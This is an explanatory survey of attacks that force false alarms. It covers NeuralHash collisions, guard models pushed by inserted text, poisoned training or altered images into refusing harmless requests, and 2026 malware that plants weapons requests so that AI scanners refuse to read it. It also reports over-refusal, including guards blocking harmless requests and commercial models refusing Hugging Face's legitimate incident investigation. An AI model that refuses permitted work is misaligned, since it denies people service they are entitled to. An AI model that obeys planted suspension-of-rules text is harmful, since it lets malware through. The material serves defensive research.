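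Forcing a match with Apple's list amounts to framing someone. Any match would indicate that the account held a copy of a known abuse image, so an attacker would not need to choose among accusations, as they must with guard models that name a category of harm. The suspect would be whoever stored the picture, such as a person who saved an innocent-looking photo from a group chat, and the person who altered the photo might never come to Apple's attention.

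Struppek and colleagues describe two uses for such pictures. An attacker could spread them across many devices to frame innocent people or overwhelm the detection system with false alarms. A government could also alter pictures popular with its critics so that they match the list, release them on social media, and use the matches to find out who has saved them.

### The secret list and the threshold of 30

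An attacker first has to know a code on Apple's list. Apple encrypted the list on the phone and hid the result of each comparison, so nobody could discover listed codes by testing pictures. However, the blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that anyone who knows of a listed image and has NeuralHash can compute its code. Struppek and colleagues expected a determined attacker could obtain at least some of the codes. The secrecy would stop pranksters more reliably than it would stop people who already trade in the material, or a government with access to the list.

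The next safeguard was a minimum number of matches before an account was flagged. Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and got three false matches. It got none in a separate test on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. To be cautious, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photos, and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. It expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches.

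The numbers can be checked roughly. If false matches happen independently at a rate p, an account with N photos has λ = Np of them on average, and the probability of at least 30 is

P = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32, ...

For an account with five million photos, λ is 5 and P is about 1 in 35 trillion. With one million photos, λ is 1 and P falls to about 1 in 10³³. Apple had said it assumed a library larger than any customer's, and the result confirms how cautious it was about accidental matches.

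The formula does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker's matches are not independent accidents. At the success rate that Struppek and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to alter about 33 pictures to obtain 30 matches. Raising the threshold from 30 to 60 would make an accidental flag far less likely but would only double the number of pictures an attacker had to alter. The attacker would still have to get all the pictures into one person's iCloud library, which would be hard for a stranger but fairly easy for someone with access to the victim's unlocked phone.

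The threshold helps against flooding because an account raises no alarm until it has enough matches. Apple enforced this with threshold secret sharing, which splits a decryption key into pieces so that a set number of pieces rebuilds it and any smaller number reveals nothing. If a forged picture went viral and landed once in each of a million libraries, it would trigger no alarms. The drawback is that the system would also ignore accounts with a small number of real matches.

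### A second hash and a human reviewer

Apple's main answer to forged pictures was a second perceptual hash, which it did not name. Once an account passed the threshold, the server would run this hash on small copies of the matching pictures and compare them with the known material again, and a person would review only the confirmed matches. Apple wrote that it chose the second hash to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to match under NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork noted that Apple had not mentioned this step in its original announcement.

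An attacker who has NeuralHash can test whether a forged picture works against it, but can't run the same test on a second hash that runs only on Apple's servers. Pictures tuned to fool one network sometimes fool another, though, and the second hash might eventually leak, which would make it much less useful. Nobody outside Apple could measure how much protection it gave.

The second hash would matter most against flooding, because it takes no human time. Suppose attackers get 30 forged pictures into each of 100,000 libraries. Without the second hash, reviewers would have to check three million small pictures, which would take about 4,200 hours at five seconds each. If the second hash wrongly confirmed one forged picture in a thousand, they would have to check only 3,000, which would take about four hours.

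The last safeguard was a human reviewer, since Apple promised that its system would never file a report automatically. Reviewers had no copy of the original images to compare with, so they would judge only whether the pictures they saw were CSAM. If the pictures showed dogs or a protest march, the reviewers would leave the account alone and pass the case to Apple's engineers.

This is a strong defence against framing, because an altered picture that looks harmless enough for the victim to save will also look harmless to the reviewer. But the reviewer sees only a small copy, and could find it hard to judge a legal sexual picture of a young-looking adult. None of the safeguards would help someone whose enemy had put real abuse images into their account. Both hashes would match and the reviewer would correctly identify the images, but the wrong person would be blamed. Abelson and colleagues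 count intimate partners among the people who could abuse a scanner on a phone.

Apple's August plan also included a monitor whose false alarms would do much less harm. A classifier in the Messages app would warn children about sexually explicit pictures. If an attacker sent a child under 13 a harmless picture altered to trigger the classifier, and the child opened it despite two warnings, parents who had signed up for notices would get one. The picture would stay on the child's phone, so the parents could see that it was harmless. Neither Apple nor the police would be notified.

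### The dispute over scanning on the phone

In October 2021, Abelson and 13 other well-known security researchers published their objections to client-side scanning in general. Client-side scanning searches data on the user's own device instead of on a company's server. Its supporters present it as a way to detect serious crime while leaving messages encrypted in transit. Abelson and colleagues reply that encryption makes little difference if software has already searched the message, and that scanning everyone's devices should face the same legal limits as wiretapping. Unlike antivirus software, which scans a device on its owner's behalf, this kind of scanner works against the owner.

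Much of their argument concerns the list of codes. A phone can't determine which picture a code represents, so the same system could search for political material if someone added codes for it. Apple had planned to guard against this by using only codes that at least two child safety organisations, from countries under different governments, had submitted independently. Every customer would get the same list as part of the operating system, and outside auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing to it. Even if a code for a harmless picture got onto the list, a reviewer would have to go along with the deception before anyone came to harm. Apple also said it would refuse any request to add other material.

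These measures protect well against a corrupt supplier or a single government acting in secret, but Abelson and colleagues worried about a government that could openly pressure Apple through its laws. They argued that only policy decisions kept the scanner to illegal abuse images, and that a software update could extend it from pictures to text, voice or video. Apple's promise to refuse such demands is also a policy decision. The political attack that Struppek and colleagues imagined alters pictures to match codes already on the list, so the two-country rule would not prevent it. The government would still need Apple's servers and its reviewers' cooperation to learn any names, so this attack also depends on whether Apple refuses.

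The disagreement would therefore remain even if Apple had found a hash that nobody could fool, because the objection about expanding the list would still apply. Human review answers most of the worry about forged pictures, but it does not make the scanner any harder to repurpose. Abelson and colleagues wrote that Apple had used some of the best people in security and cryptography and still had not produced a trustworthy design. They concluded that no design could offer the police substantial benefits without undue risk to law-abiding people.

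Apple's assurances depended on outside researchers being able to inspect the code on the phone, but that access also gave attackers the NeuralHash network. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, an older perceptual hash, was available only under a nondisclosure agreement. This gave attackers less to work with but left the public unable to check it, and the same was true of Apple's second hash.

### Detection in 2026

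Perceptual hashing remains in wide use on companies' servers. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends it for known images and classifiers for new ones, which a list of codes can't catch until someone has reported them. ROOST, which makes free moderation software, cites a wave of AI-generated abuse images in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) as one reason classifiers now matter more.

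On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for such images, free to organisations that it approves. It also published a model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it falls short. According to ROOST, this was the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

The card emphasizes precision, the share of flagged pictures that are abusive. In a test on user-uploaded pictures, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 100 pictures, the new one would flag 52 and catch about as many abusive ones, so each flag is about twice as likely to be right. At fal, a company that tested the classifier early, reviewers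 confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, but not the other 28%.

ROOST reports that, according to the card, the classifier's precision can also be very different on real traffic than on a test set. Axelsson's point about intrusion detectors applies here too. Abusive pictures are likely to be much rarer on an ordinary site than in a test set, and a larger share of the flags will then be false.

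Human review is therefore a necessity. OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged pictures and to report them to NCMEC.

The card also discloses missed detections. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are typical, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed, even without an attacker. ROOST adds that results were weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

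The card pays less attention to deliberate false alarms. It has sections on offline tests, demographic groups, live traffic and trials with partners, but none on pictures altered on purpose. A classifier is easier to attack than NeuralHash in some ways. The attacker doesn't need to learn what is on a secret list, and a picture only has to push a score over a threshold rather than match 96 bits exactly. But the classifier runs on OpenAI's servers, so attackers can't take its parameters from a phone as they did with NeuralHash.

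## Guard models made to block harmless requests, 2024 to 2026

Guard models screen the requests sent to a chatbot or the answers it gives. Most are language models that a developer has trained further to judge whether content is safe. Meta's Llama Guard series, which anyone can download, is a common example.

For a request made up of a picture I and a text T, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, write the guard's output as

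G(I, T) = (y, c).

Here y is "safe" or "unsafe", and c is a category from a fixed list, given only when y is "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 Vision, which reads pictures as well as text, has 13 categories, including violent crimes, defamation and false information about elections. The service passes a request judged safe to the chatbot, but rejects one judged unsafe and tells the user which category it violated. No person checks the verdict first, whereas Apple's reviewers would have done so.

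Attackers who trigger a false alarm on their own request harm only themselves. The attack becomes useful to them when the content that triggers the alarm ends up in someone else's request. That person then gets a refusal to an ordinary question, and if this happens every time, they can no longer use the service.

A denial-of-service attack stops people from using a service, usually by overloading it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes one that overloads guards with text that takes too long to judge. In one test, the system was set to block any action the guard hadn't judged within 30 seconds. The guard blocked 34 of 55 actions by an AI agent using the web, and the agent completed 3 of its 10 tasks instead of 5. In another test, the guard used up its text allowance and let through malicious content it would normally have blocked. A forced false alarm doesn't require overload, because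 the guard promptly gives the wrong verdict, so faster hardware and longer time limits don't help.

### Text inserted into another person's requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made one of the first studies of this attack, which they posted in 2024 and later revised. In their main scenario the victim uses a program that adds a stored text, called a prompt template, to whatever the victim types. The attacker alters the template. If f is the guard, m the victim's request, t the original template and t′ the altered one, the attacker wants

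f(m + t) = safe and f(m + t′) = unsafe, for every harmless request m.

The attacker has to choose t′ without knowing what the victim will ask. Zhang, Xiong and Mao therefore developed their insertions on one set of harmless requests and tested them on another. The requests included general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading comprehension.

They considered four positions that an attacker might be in:

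| Attacker's position | What the attacker can do | Share of harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| White-box insertion | Alter the template, with access to the guard's parameters | Llama Guard 3: 97.4%, with 30 characters |
| Black-box insertion | Alter the template and see how the system responds to test requests | Llama Guard 3: 51–87%; GPT-3.5: 16–53%; GPT-4o: 12–16% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | Add examples to the model's further training | GPT-3.5: 57.4%; GPT-4o: 2.3% |
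| Poisoned fine-tuning with a trigger | Add training examples and also insert a phrase into requests | GPT-3.5: 77.8%; GPT-4o: 12.5% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are chatbots that refuse requests because of their own training, so in those rows the attack made the chatbot itself refuse and involved no separate guard.

The white-box attack searched for insertions that were reliable, short and unlike an openly harmful request, so that someone skimming the template might miss them. The 30-character insertion used only English words and went at the end of the request. The researchers also tried banning a list of toxic words, which produced insertions that a defender searching templates only for those words would have missed. These were longer, at about 49 characters, but the success rate on Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 97%.

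The insertions worked best on short requests and at a fixed position. Moving the insertion from the end of the request to a random place cut the success rate from 98.8% to 83.5% on Llama Guard 3, and from 96.3% to 53.5% on the first Llama Guard. The attack's average success rate over the seven white-box settings was 75.5% on the first Llama Guard, 89.5% on the second and 93.2% on the third. Zhang, Xiong and Mao conclude that the developers had neglected forced false alarms as they improved the guards. They may be right, but three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and all three failed almost every time when the insertion came at the end.

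GPT-4o resisted much better than GPT-3.5. The paper attributes this to stronger reasoning but did not test the effect of reasoning separately. Both chatbots are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

According to the paper's summary, 20 poisoned examples made ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) refuse 78% of requests that contained a harmless-looking phrase the examples had taught it to refuse. The attacker therefore needed access to both the training data and the victim's requests. An attacker who could only add ten poisoned examples reached a refusal rate of 57.4%.

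### How the attacker reaches the victim

An attacker who can rewrite files on the victim's computer could do other damage, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao argue that a refused request attracts less suspicion than a crashed program. They also list easier ways to carry out the attack, such as offering people a ready-made template to download or corrupting one part of a system of AI agents. In the simplest cases, a user who notices many refusals can easily fix the problem by inspecting the template and deleting the inserted text.

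The attacks are harder for the guard's operator to stop. The researchers tried two existing defences. One makes random changes to the text before the guard reads it, and the other adds protective text. At least 40% of the attacks still worked. The defences also made the guard much less accurate, so that it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

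Later attacks did not need access to the victim's computer. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, attacked chatbots that look up documents before they answer. The attacker plants a text in the collection, for example by editing a public web page, and the chatbot refuses to answer when it finds that text alongside the useful documents. Without access to the search system or the chatbot, the researchers made GPT-4 refuse 79% of the targeted questions from one collection, but only about 25% from each of two others. The planted texts made up about 0.1% or less of each collection. The attacker had to know the questions in advance.

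Attackers can also cause refusals by altering pictures, since people often take pictures from the internet and ask a chatbot about them. In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) imagine a company that publishes slightly altered pictures so that a rival's chatbot will refuse to discuss them. Users may then decide that the company's own chatbot, which still answers, is better. On one model, more than 88% of harmless questions about altered pictures led to refusals, while models the attack did not target almost never refused. As with GPT-3.5, the refusals came from the chatbot, not a guard.

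### A picture that has to work with any question

Shi and colleagues applied this attack to guards. Their attacker alters ordinary pictures, such as landscapes and pets, and posts them where people look for pictures to use. When someone downloads one and asks an online service to edit or describe it, the guard rejects the request.

The attacker chooses the picture but not the words that will come with it. Shi and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle. If δ is the change to picture I, and 𝒯 is the set of requests that users might plausibly make, the attacker wants

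G(I + δ, T) = (unsafe, c) for every T in 𝒯, while no colour value changes by more than ε.

A digital picture stores the red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Shi and colleagues set ε to 8 or 16 steps on that scale.

They compared their attack with two older approaches. The method from Shao and colleagues adjusts a picture until it triggers refusals with a set of sample questions. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, it succeeded 96.5% of the time with those questions, but only 68.7% of the time with new, realistic requests. The other approach alters the picture so that the guard's internal description of it resembles that of one truly unsafe picture. Its two versions succeeded only 59.2% and 62.2% of the time with the realistic requests, apparently because the altered picture had picked up peculiarities of the one it imitated.

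Shi and colleagues instead moved the guard's description of the harmless picture towards what many unsafe pictures have in common, and used sample questions only as a check. Their attack reached 82.8% in the same test. It reached about 38% when it used a single unsafe picture as the target and about 85% when it used a hundred. When the guard received the altered picture with no text, it raised a false alarm at least 75% of the time.

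GPT-4o mini, a language model, wrote the realistic requests, ten for each picture. For a photo of a small van parked in a residential street, they included questions about the paint and the number plate, and requests to remove the background or splash mud on the wheels. The pictures came from two public collections, 100 each from TextVQA and VQAv2. The table gives the share of these requests that each guard wrongly rejected.

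| Guard | TextVQA, ε = 8 | TextVQA, ε = 16 | VQAv2, ε = 8 | VQAv2, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA Guard | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

Doubling the permitted change added only about 2 to 5 percentage points. ShieldVLM reasons about the picture and the text together before it answers. It did best in every column but still rejected at least 70% of the requests, so any protection from its reasoning was small.

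The formula requires the same picture to be blocked with every request. The success rates don't show this, because they appear to be averages over about a thousand pairs of pictures and requests. An average of 83% could mean that 83 pictures out of 100 were always blocked, or that every picture was blocked with about eight requests in ten. In the second case, users could often get past the guard by rephrasing.

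An altered template gets nearly all of one victim's requests blocked. An altered picture can reach many people, but each of them loses only the requests that include it and can usually find another picture. Shi and colleagues expect repeated false alarms to make people distrust the guard and perhaps switch it off, which would expose them to real harm. Their experiments did not include any users, so this prediction is untested, as are similar predictions made about intrusion detectors in 2001.

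### From an alarm to a chosen accusation

Shi and colleagues also tried to control which category the guard gives with its "unsafe" verdict, by using only unsafe pictures from that category. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, this worked in 80.6% of attempts for "violent crimes" and 79.8% for "sex-related crimes". On LLaVA Guard, it worked in 76.7% of attempts for the violence and cruelty category and 77.3% for the sexual content category.

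These rates are only a few percentage points below the rates for forcing any false alarm. In the four-label example at the start, an attacker who could force an alarm could not be sure of choosing the accusation. Against these two guards, the attacker needed little more than a different set of reference pictures to choose it, and came much closer to dictating the report.

Shi and colleagues tried only two categories on each guard, and all four concern things a picture can show. Defamation and false information about elections depend mainly on what a text claims, so it may be harder to make a photo of a van trigger those categories, though nobody has measured this.

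The category matters most when a service does more than reject the request. Shi and colleagues warn that a service may escalate its response after repeated violations. It would then punish the person who uploaded the picture, much as Apple's system might have blamed whoever had stored a forged match. Several violent or sexual requests on an account's record put the user in a worse position than several unexplained errors. However, Shi and colleagues tested only the guard's output and did not show any service taking such action.

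### Other guards, blurring and compression

The altered pictures rarely worked on guards other than the one the attackers had tuned them for, with success rates between 0.7% and 3.7% across all pairs of different guards. Pictures tuned for Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 0.9% of the time on LLaVA Guard and 3.7% on Qwen Guard. Shi and colleagues explain that each guard uses a different network to turn pictures into numbers, so a change that makes one guard classify a picture as unsafe has little effect on another.

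This helps a company attacking its rival, since its own guard keeps working, but it seriously limits most other attackers, who have to know which guard a service uses and have its parameters. That is realistic for the four guards in the study, which are free to download. Shi and colleagues did not test the attack on guards that their owners keep private, or on a downloaded guard that a service had trained further on its own data. Such training might change a guard enough for the attack to fail.

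Text insertions transferred better between related guards. The insertions that Zhang, Xiong and Mao developed on Llama Guard 3 also worked 65.8% of the time on Llama Guard 2, which comes from the same family of language models. They worked 27.8% of the time on the first Llama Guard and 0.7% on GPT-4o. A service therefore can't assume that a second guard will catch the first one's mistakes unless the two are really different. Even then, an attacker could try to tune a single picture for both. Shao and colleagues wrote their attack so that it could target several models at once. The low transfer rates come from attacks tuned for one guard, so they may understate the risk from attackers who know of both.

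Many services compress or resize pictures before checking them, which might destroy a carefully tuned change. Shi and colleagues tried three such steps on pictures with ε = 8, using Llama Guard 3 Vision:

| Step before the guard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.0% |
| Smoothing | 61.4% |

Even the best of the three steps left more than 60% of the requests blocked. The attackers had not designed their images to withstand any of these steps, and an attacker who knew that a service always smoothed its images might be able to make ones that still worked after smoothing.

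Shi and colleagues did not report how the same steps affected the guard's ability to recognise unsafe pictures. Shao and colleagues did measure how defences affected the accuracy of the chatbots they attacked. Adding random noise to the pictures weakened the attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 92% to about 80%. Cleaning the pictures with a second AI model lowered it to 78%. Training the chatbot on altered pictures also made it less accurate, and it still refused about 60% of the time.

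The attack also depends on people not noticing the change. Shi and colleagues describe the altered pictures as visually indistinguishable from the originals. They support this with examples and with LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, with 0 meaning no difference. Their pictures scored 0.21 with ε = 8 and 0.31 with ε = 16, which they consider low, but they did not ask people whether they could see the change. People who download a picture seldom have the original to compare it with, so they might mistake slight damage for ordinary poor quality.

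### False alarms without an attacker

The false-alarm rates of the four guards in the study rose from between 0.0% and 0.4% on unaltered pictures to around 80% under attack. The jump looks enormous because the starting rate was so low. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that this low rate is "a property of the filtering, not of the guards". Shi and colleagues had kept only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision judged safe, and had replaced any request that set off an alarm when paired with an unaltered picture.

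The attack results are still valid, because this filtering ensures that the alteration caused the alarms. Zhang, Guan and colleagues agree that it was the right choice for that purpose. But because of the filtering, we can't learn from the study how often these guards block harmless requests when nobody is attacking them.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured the normal false alarm rates of three other guards, with 100 harmless requests in each test. On ordinary text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 request, WildGuard 13 and GuardReasoner-VL 14. On harmless requests that other researchers had chosen for sounding dangerous, the same guards blocked 10, 78 and 76. These were written requests, not photos, so the numbers can't simply replace the near-zero rates in the attack study. They show that a guard's normal false alarm rate can be far from zero and depends heavily on what people ask.

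The guard's normal rate of mistaken blocks also affects how easily an operator could notice an attack. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests a day, 100 of them contain an altered picture, and the guard blocks 80 of those 100. If it normally blocks 1% of harmless requests, the attack raises the daily total from 100 to about 179. If it normally blocks 14%, the total rises from 1,400 to about 1,466, which the operator could mistake for normal daily variation. The operator would have a better chance of finding the attack by checking whether blocked requests from many users contained the same picture.

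It also helps to know whether the guard or the chatbot produced each refusal. When a guard blocks a request, the service usually sends a fixed message in place of the chatbot's answer, so an operator can count those messages separately from the chatbot's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues show that a combined total can hide large differences in how much the guard contributes. In one test, they sent two systems 100 harmful requests as pictures of text. The first system refused all 100, with 99 of the refusals coming from the guard. The second refused 91, all of them coming from the chatbot.

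The guard in the second system could read only text, so altered pictures couldn't affect it, but it also couldn't detect anything harmful in a picture. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as text and none when the same words were sent as pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both, blocked 99 in each format, but it also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in pictures and 81 of 100 harmless ones that sounded dangerous. Zhang, Guan and colleagues note that a guard that reads more kinds of content will block more harmless requests, which gives an attacker more ways to deny service to others.

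*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models from several companies and found none that did well at both blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Granite-3.2-5B, one of the stricter models, blocked 34% of harmless requests and still let through 51% of harmful ones.

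## Malware that makes an AI scanner refuse to read it, 2026

A forced false alarm usually hurts someone whose content is harmless, such as a user whose question about a van is rejected by a guard model. In 2026 malware authors tried to use a false alarm to protect a harmful file. They put a request for help with a forbidden subject, such as nuclear weapons, above their malicious code, so that a language model checking the file might refuse to continue before reaching the code.

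The trick uses one safety system to disrupt another. The scanner uses a language model to judge whether a file is malicious. The model also has protection against misuse, either from its training or from a separate guard, which makes it refuse requests for help with weapons. That protection may react to text in the file as if the scanner's operator had typed it. This is a false alarm, since the operator only wants to know whether the file is safe, but it can make the scanner miss the malware.

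The attacker wants the model to recognise the planted request as forbidden and refuse it, whereas most prompt injections work only if the model obeys the planted text. Training a model to refuse more reliably could therefore make this attack work better.

### The Python packages of June

On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of six packages on PyPI, the public index where Python programmers download code. The genuine packages serve researchers in genomics and related fields (Raj, 2026, *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*). Loading a malicious version ran a hidden program that stole passwords and access keys and tried to spread to other projects.

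Most of that program was in a JavaScript file of about 5.4 megabytes. The first 99 lines were a comment, which is text that a computer skips when it runs the code. The comment said that all safety rules were suspended and asked for detailed help with biological and nuclear weapons. All the working code was on line 101. A scanner that read only the start of the file to save time might have missed this code even if its model never refused.

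The security company Socket described the same comment in a wider campaign. Its report, *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, lists 23 newly found package versions, which brought the campaign's total on PyPI to 60. Socket expected the comment to work only in "weak pipelines", which feed the start of a file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted. There it might cause a refusal, confuse the model or lead it to a hasty verdict. Rules that look for known patterns and tools that parse the code or watch what it does would still work.

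Comments inside the file couldn't hide how the attackers had uploaded the packages. They had used Bun for all six, a program for running JavaScript that the usual tools for publishing Python packages don't use. Raj calls this an immediate red flag. Raj's company, Endor Labs, reported the packages, and all six were in quarantine within 30 minutes.

### GuardBreaker

In August the security company ESET reported the same idea in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses.

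Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that the group typically targets transport and energy companies and has passed suitable victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already described in July how the infection worked.

ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected its targets to use AI in their defences. In other recent attacks, the group had checked whether a victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools. The comment was much simpler than the 99 lines in the Python packages and took almost no effort to add, so the group had little to lose if it didn't work.

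### Evidence that a scanner stopped

The forbidden subjects in the planted text make the attackers' aim fairly clear, but the files don't show whether it worked. None of Socket, Raj or ESET names a scanner that refused to read one of these files and let it through.

Raj found stolen data arriving in the attackers' online storage about 20 minutes after they published the packages, which suggests that the malware had run on someone's machine. But the victim may not have scanned the package. Socket shows that its own AI scanner correctly described one package from the campaign. That package lacked the JavaScript file containing the comment, so the result doesn't show that the scanner could withstand the planted text.

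The only reported case of an AI model stopping is an informal test described in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. A user on X asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to scan the file and got a "Chat paused" message. The article calls this "by no means scientific" and says companies would probably configure a dedicated malware scanner better. The user could also see that the chat had stopped, so nobody mistook the pause for a clean result.

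Experiments have had mixed results on how easily a file can cause a refusal. *Acoda* (2026) added alarming but inactive code to ten programs and ran each program three times through two small language models. Each model refused in some runs, but fewer than half. Both were much weaker than current models.

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found that text about weapons had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The model treated it as dead code or prompt injection, though Guzmán Lorenzo ran each version only once. But when readable code contained functions that behaved like malware, the model refused to help in all three runs.

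The wording of the task mattered too. When Guzmán Lorenzo framed the request as a security question, the same model refused in all five runs, even though the code contained no malware. This would be worrying for scanners, since all their requests are security questions. However, the refusal count came from a search for phrases such as "malware" and "do not run", which could also appear in a useful warning. Guzmán Lorenzo checked only ten runs by hand, and agreed with the count each time.

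*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the largest collection of real samples. Cisco Talos, the security research group where Fetterman works, gathered 84 pieces of malware, dating from January 2025 to July 2026, that contain text aimed at AI analysts. In tests, the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That figure covers planted text in general, including text that asks the scanner to call the file clean, so it isn't a refusal rate.

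The clearest case of refusals obstructing real defensive work involved no planted text. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The logs were full of genuine attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff noticed the refusals and moved the work to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. The refusals delayed the staff without misleading them, but an automated scanner with no staff watching might have handled them differently.

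### A test string that always caused a refusal

Requests about weapons cause refusals only some of the time. For a while, attackers had a much more reliable method, which came from Anthropic's documentation.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic published a test string that triggered a refusal so that developers could check how their software handled one without writing a genuinely harmful request. From the Claude 4 models onwards, a safety classifier could interrupt Claude partway through an answer, sometimes after the application had already shown the user half of it. The application then received a code meaning "refusal" and no explanatory message.

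The string worked wherever Claude read it, no matter who had put it there. An outsider could type it into a form, or place it in a document, support ticket or error log that an application would later pass to Claude. Frichette demonstrated this with a file that made Claude stop as soon as Claude read it, and also lists a report of malware that used the technique.

One copy of the string could block the rest of a conversation. An application that uses a language model normally sends the earlier messages again with each new one, because the model doesn't retain them between requests. If someone adds the string to the third message of a shared chat, the application sends that message again with every later one, and Claude refuses each time, even if the new message only says hello. If the application saves its conversations, restarting it doesn't help. Someone has to delete the third message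 or start a new conversation.

Frichette also points out that if a company used Claude to check its customers' sessions for violations of its rules, a customer could stop the check by putting the string in their own session.

By May 2026 Anthropic had changed the behaviour so that the string no longer caused the refusal. This was possible because the string never varied and had no other use. Requests for help with weapons, by contrast, can take any wording, and a chatbot should still refuse them when a user makes them. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, notes that ordinary sensitive words are less predictable than the string because their effect depends on context and the provider's policy. The June packages used this less reliable kind of text.

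### Failing open and failing closed

A scanner that refuses to read a file gives no verdict on it, so the operator's software needs a rule for handling refusals. It can fail open by treating the refusal as "no finding", or fail closed by treating the file as suspicious.

| How the software treats a refusal | Harmful file | Harmless file |
|---|---|---|
| As "no finding" (fails open) | Passes: a miss | Passes, correctly |
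| As "suspicious" (fails closed) | Held, correctly | Held: a false alarm |

Two of the four results are correct only by luck, since the scanner hasn't judged the file in any of them. An attacker who can cause refusals can therefore cause misses or false alarms, depending on which rule the operator chose.

Software can fail open even if no one chose that behavior. Olejnik describes systems in which the language model also chooses which checks to run next. If the model refuses at the start, none of those checks run and the system collects no evidence. The record can still look like that of a normal completed run unless a developer has programmed the software to treat a refusal as an error.

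Failing closed protects well against the attacks found in June and August. Suppose a scanner catches a share q of the malicious files that it reads, and planted text makes it refuse a share r of the files that contain it. The system then stops

q(1 − r) of those malicious files if it fails open, and q(1 − r) + r if it fails closed.

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of the malware it reads (q), and the planted text makes it refuse to read 40% (r). It then stops 57% of the malware if it fails open, letting unread files through, and 97% if it fails closed, blocking them. Without the planted text it would stop 95%, so a malware author facing a scanner that fails closed is slightly better off leaving the text out.

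But failing closed also lets attackers block other people's harmless files. Someone who wanted to delay a rival's software release could try to add a comment about weapons to the rival's code. At the same refusal rate, the scanner would hold 40% of files with such a comment. Neither Socket nor ESET describes anyone doing this, and the attacker would need some way to change the victim's files. An open-source project that accepts contributions from strangers is more exposed than a company's private code, though a reviewer would probably notice a request for weapons in a proposed change.

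AI scanners can also refuse to read files when no attacker is involved, just as some guard models block harmless requests that sound dangerous. A scanner that holds any file it refuses to read might regularly hold harmless files on sensitive subjects, such as security tools or research on diseases.

### Checking again after a refusal

ESET recommends a third option, which is to give no language model sole authority to declare code safe and to run further checks when a model gives no answer. Olejnik similarly suggests marking the file "assessment incomplete" and checking it again with a filter that doesn't use a language model, or by another method.

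If the further check catches a share d of malicious files, the system stops q(1 − r) + rd of those with planted text. With the same numbers and a d of 80%, the system stops 89%, compared with 97% if it fails closed and 57% if it fails open. It also holds far fewer harmless files than it would by failing closed. If the further check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files it sees, refusals lead the system to hold only 0.4% of the altered harmless files, compared with 40% under failing closed. The advice therefore works against both kinds of attack, provided that the further check is reasonably accurate and the planted text doesn't affect it.

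The software first has to detect that an answer is missing. That is easy when it receives a refusal code and harder when the model writes a paragraph declining to help, which a poorly designed program might store as the report. It's safer to require a verdict in a fixed form and treat anything else as incomplete. This rule also handles files that prevent an answer in other ways. ESET mentions a JavaScript package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window.

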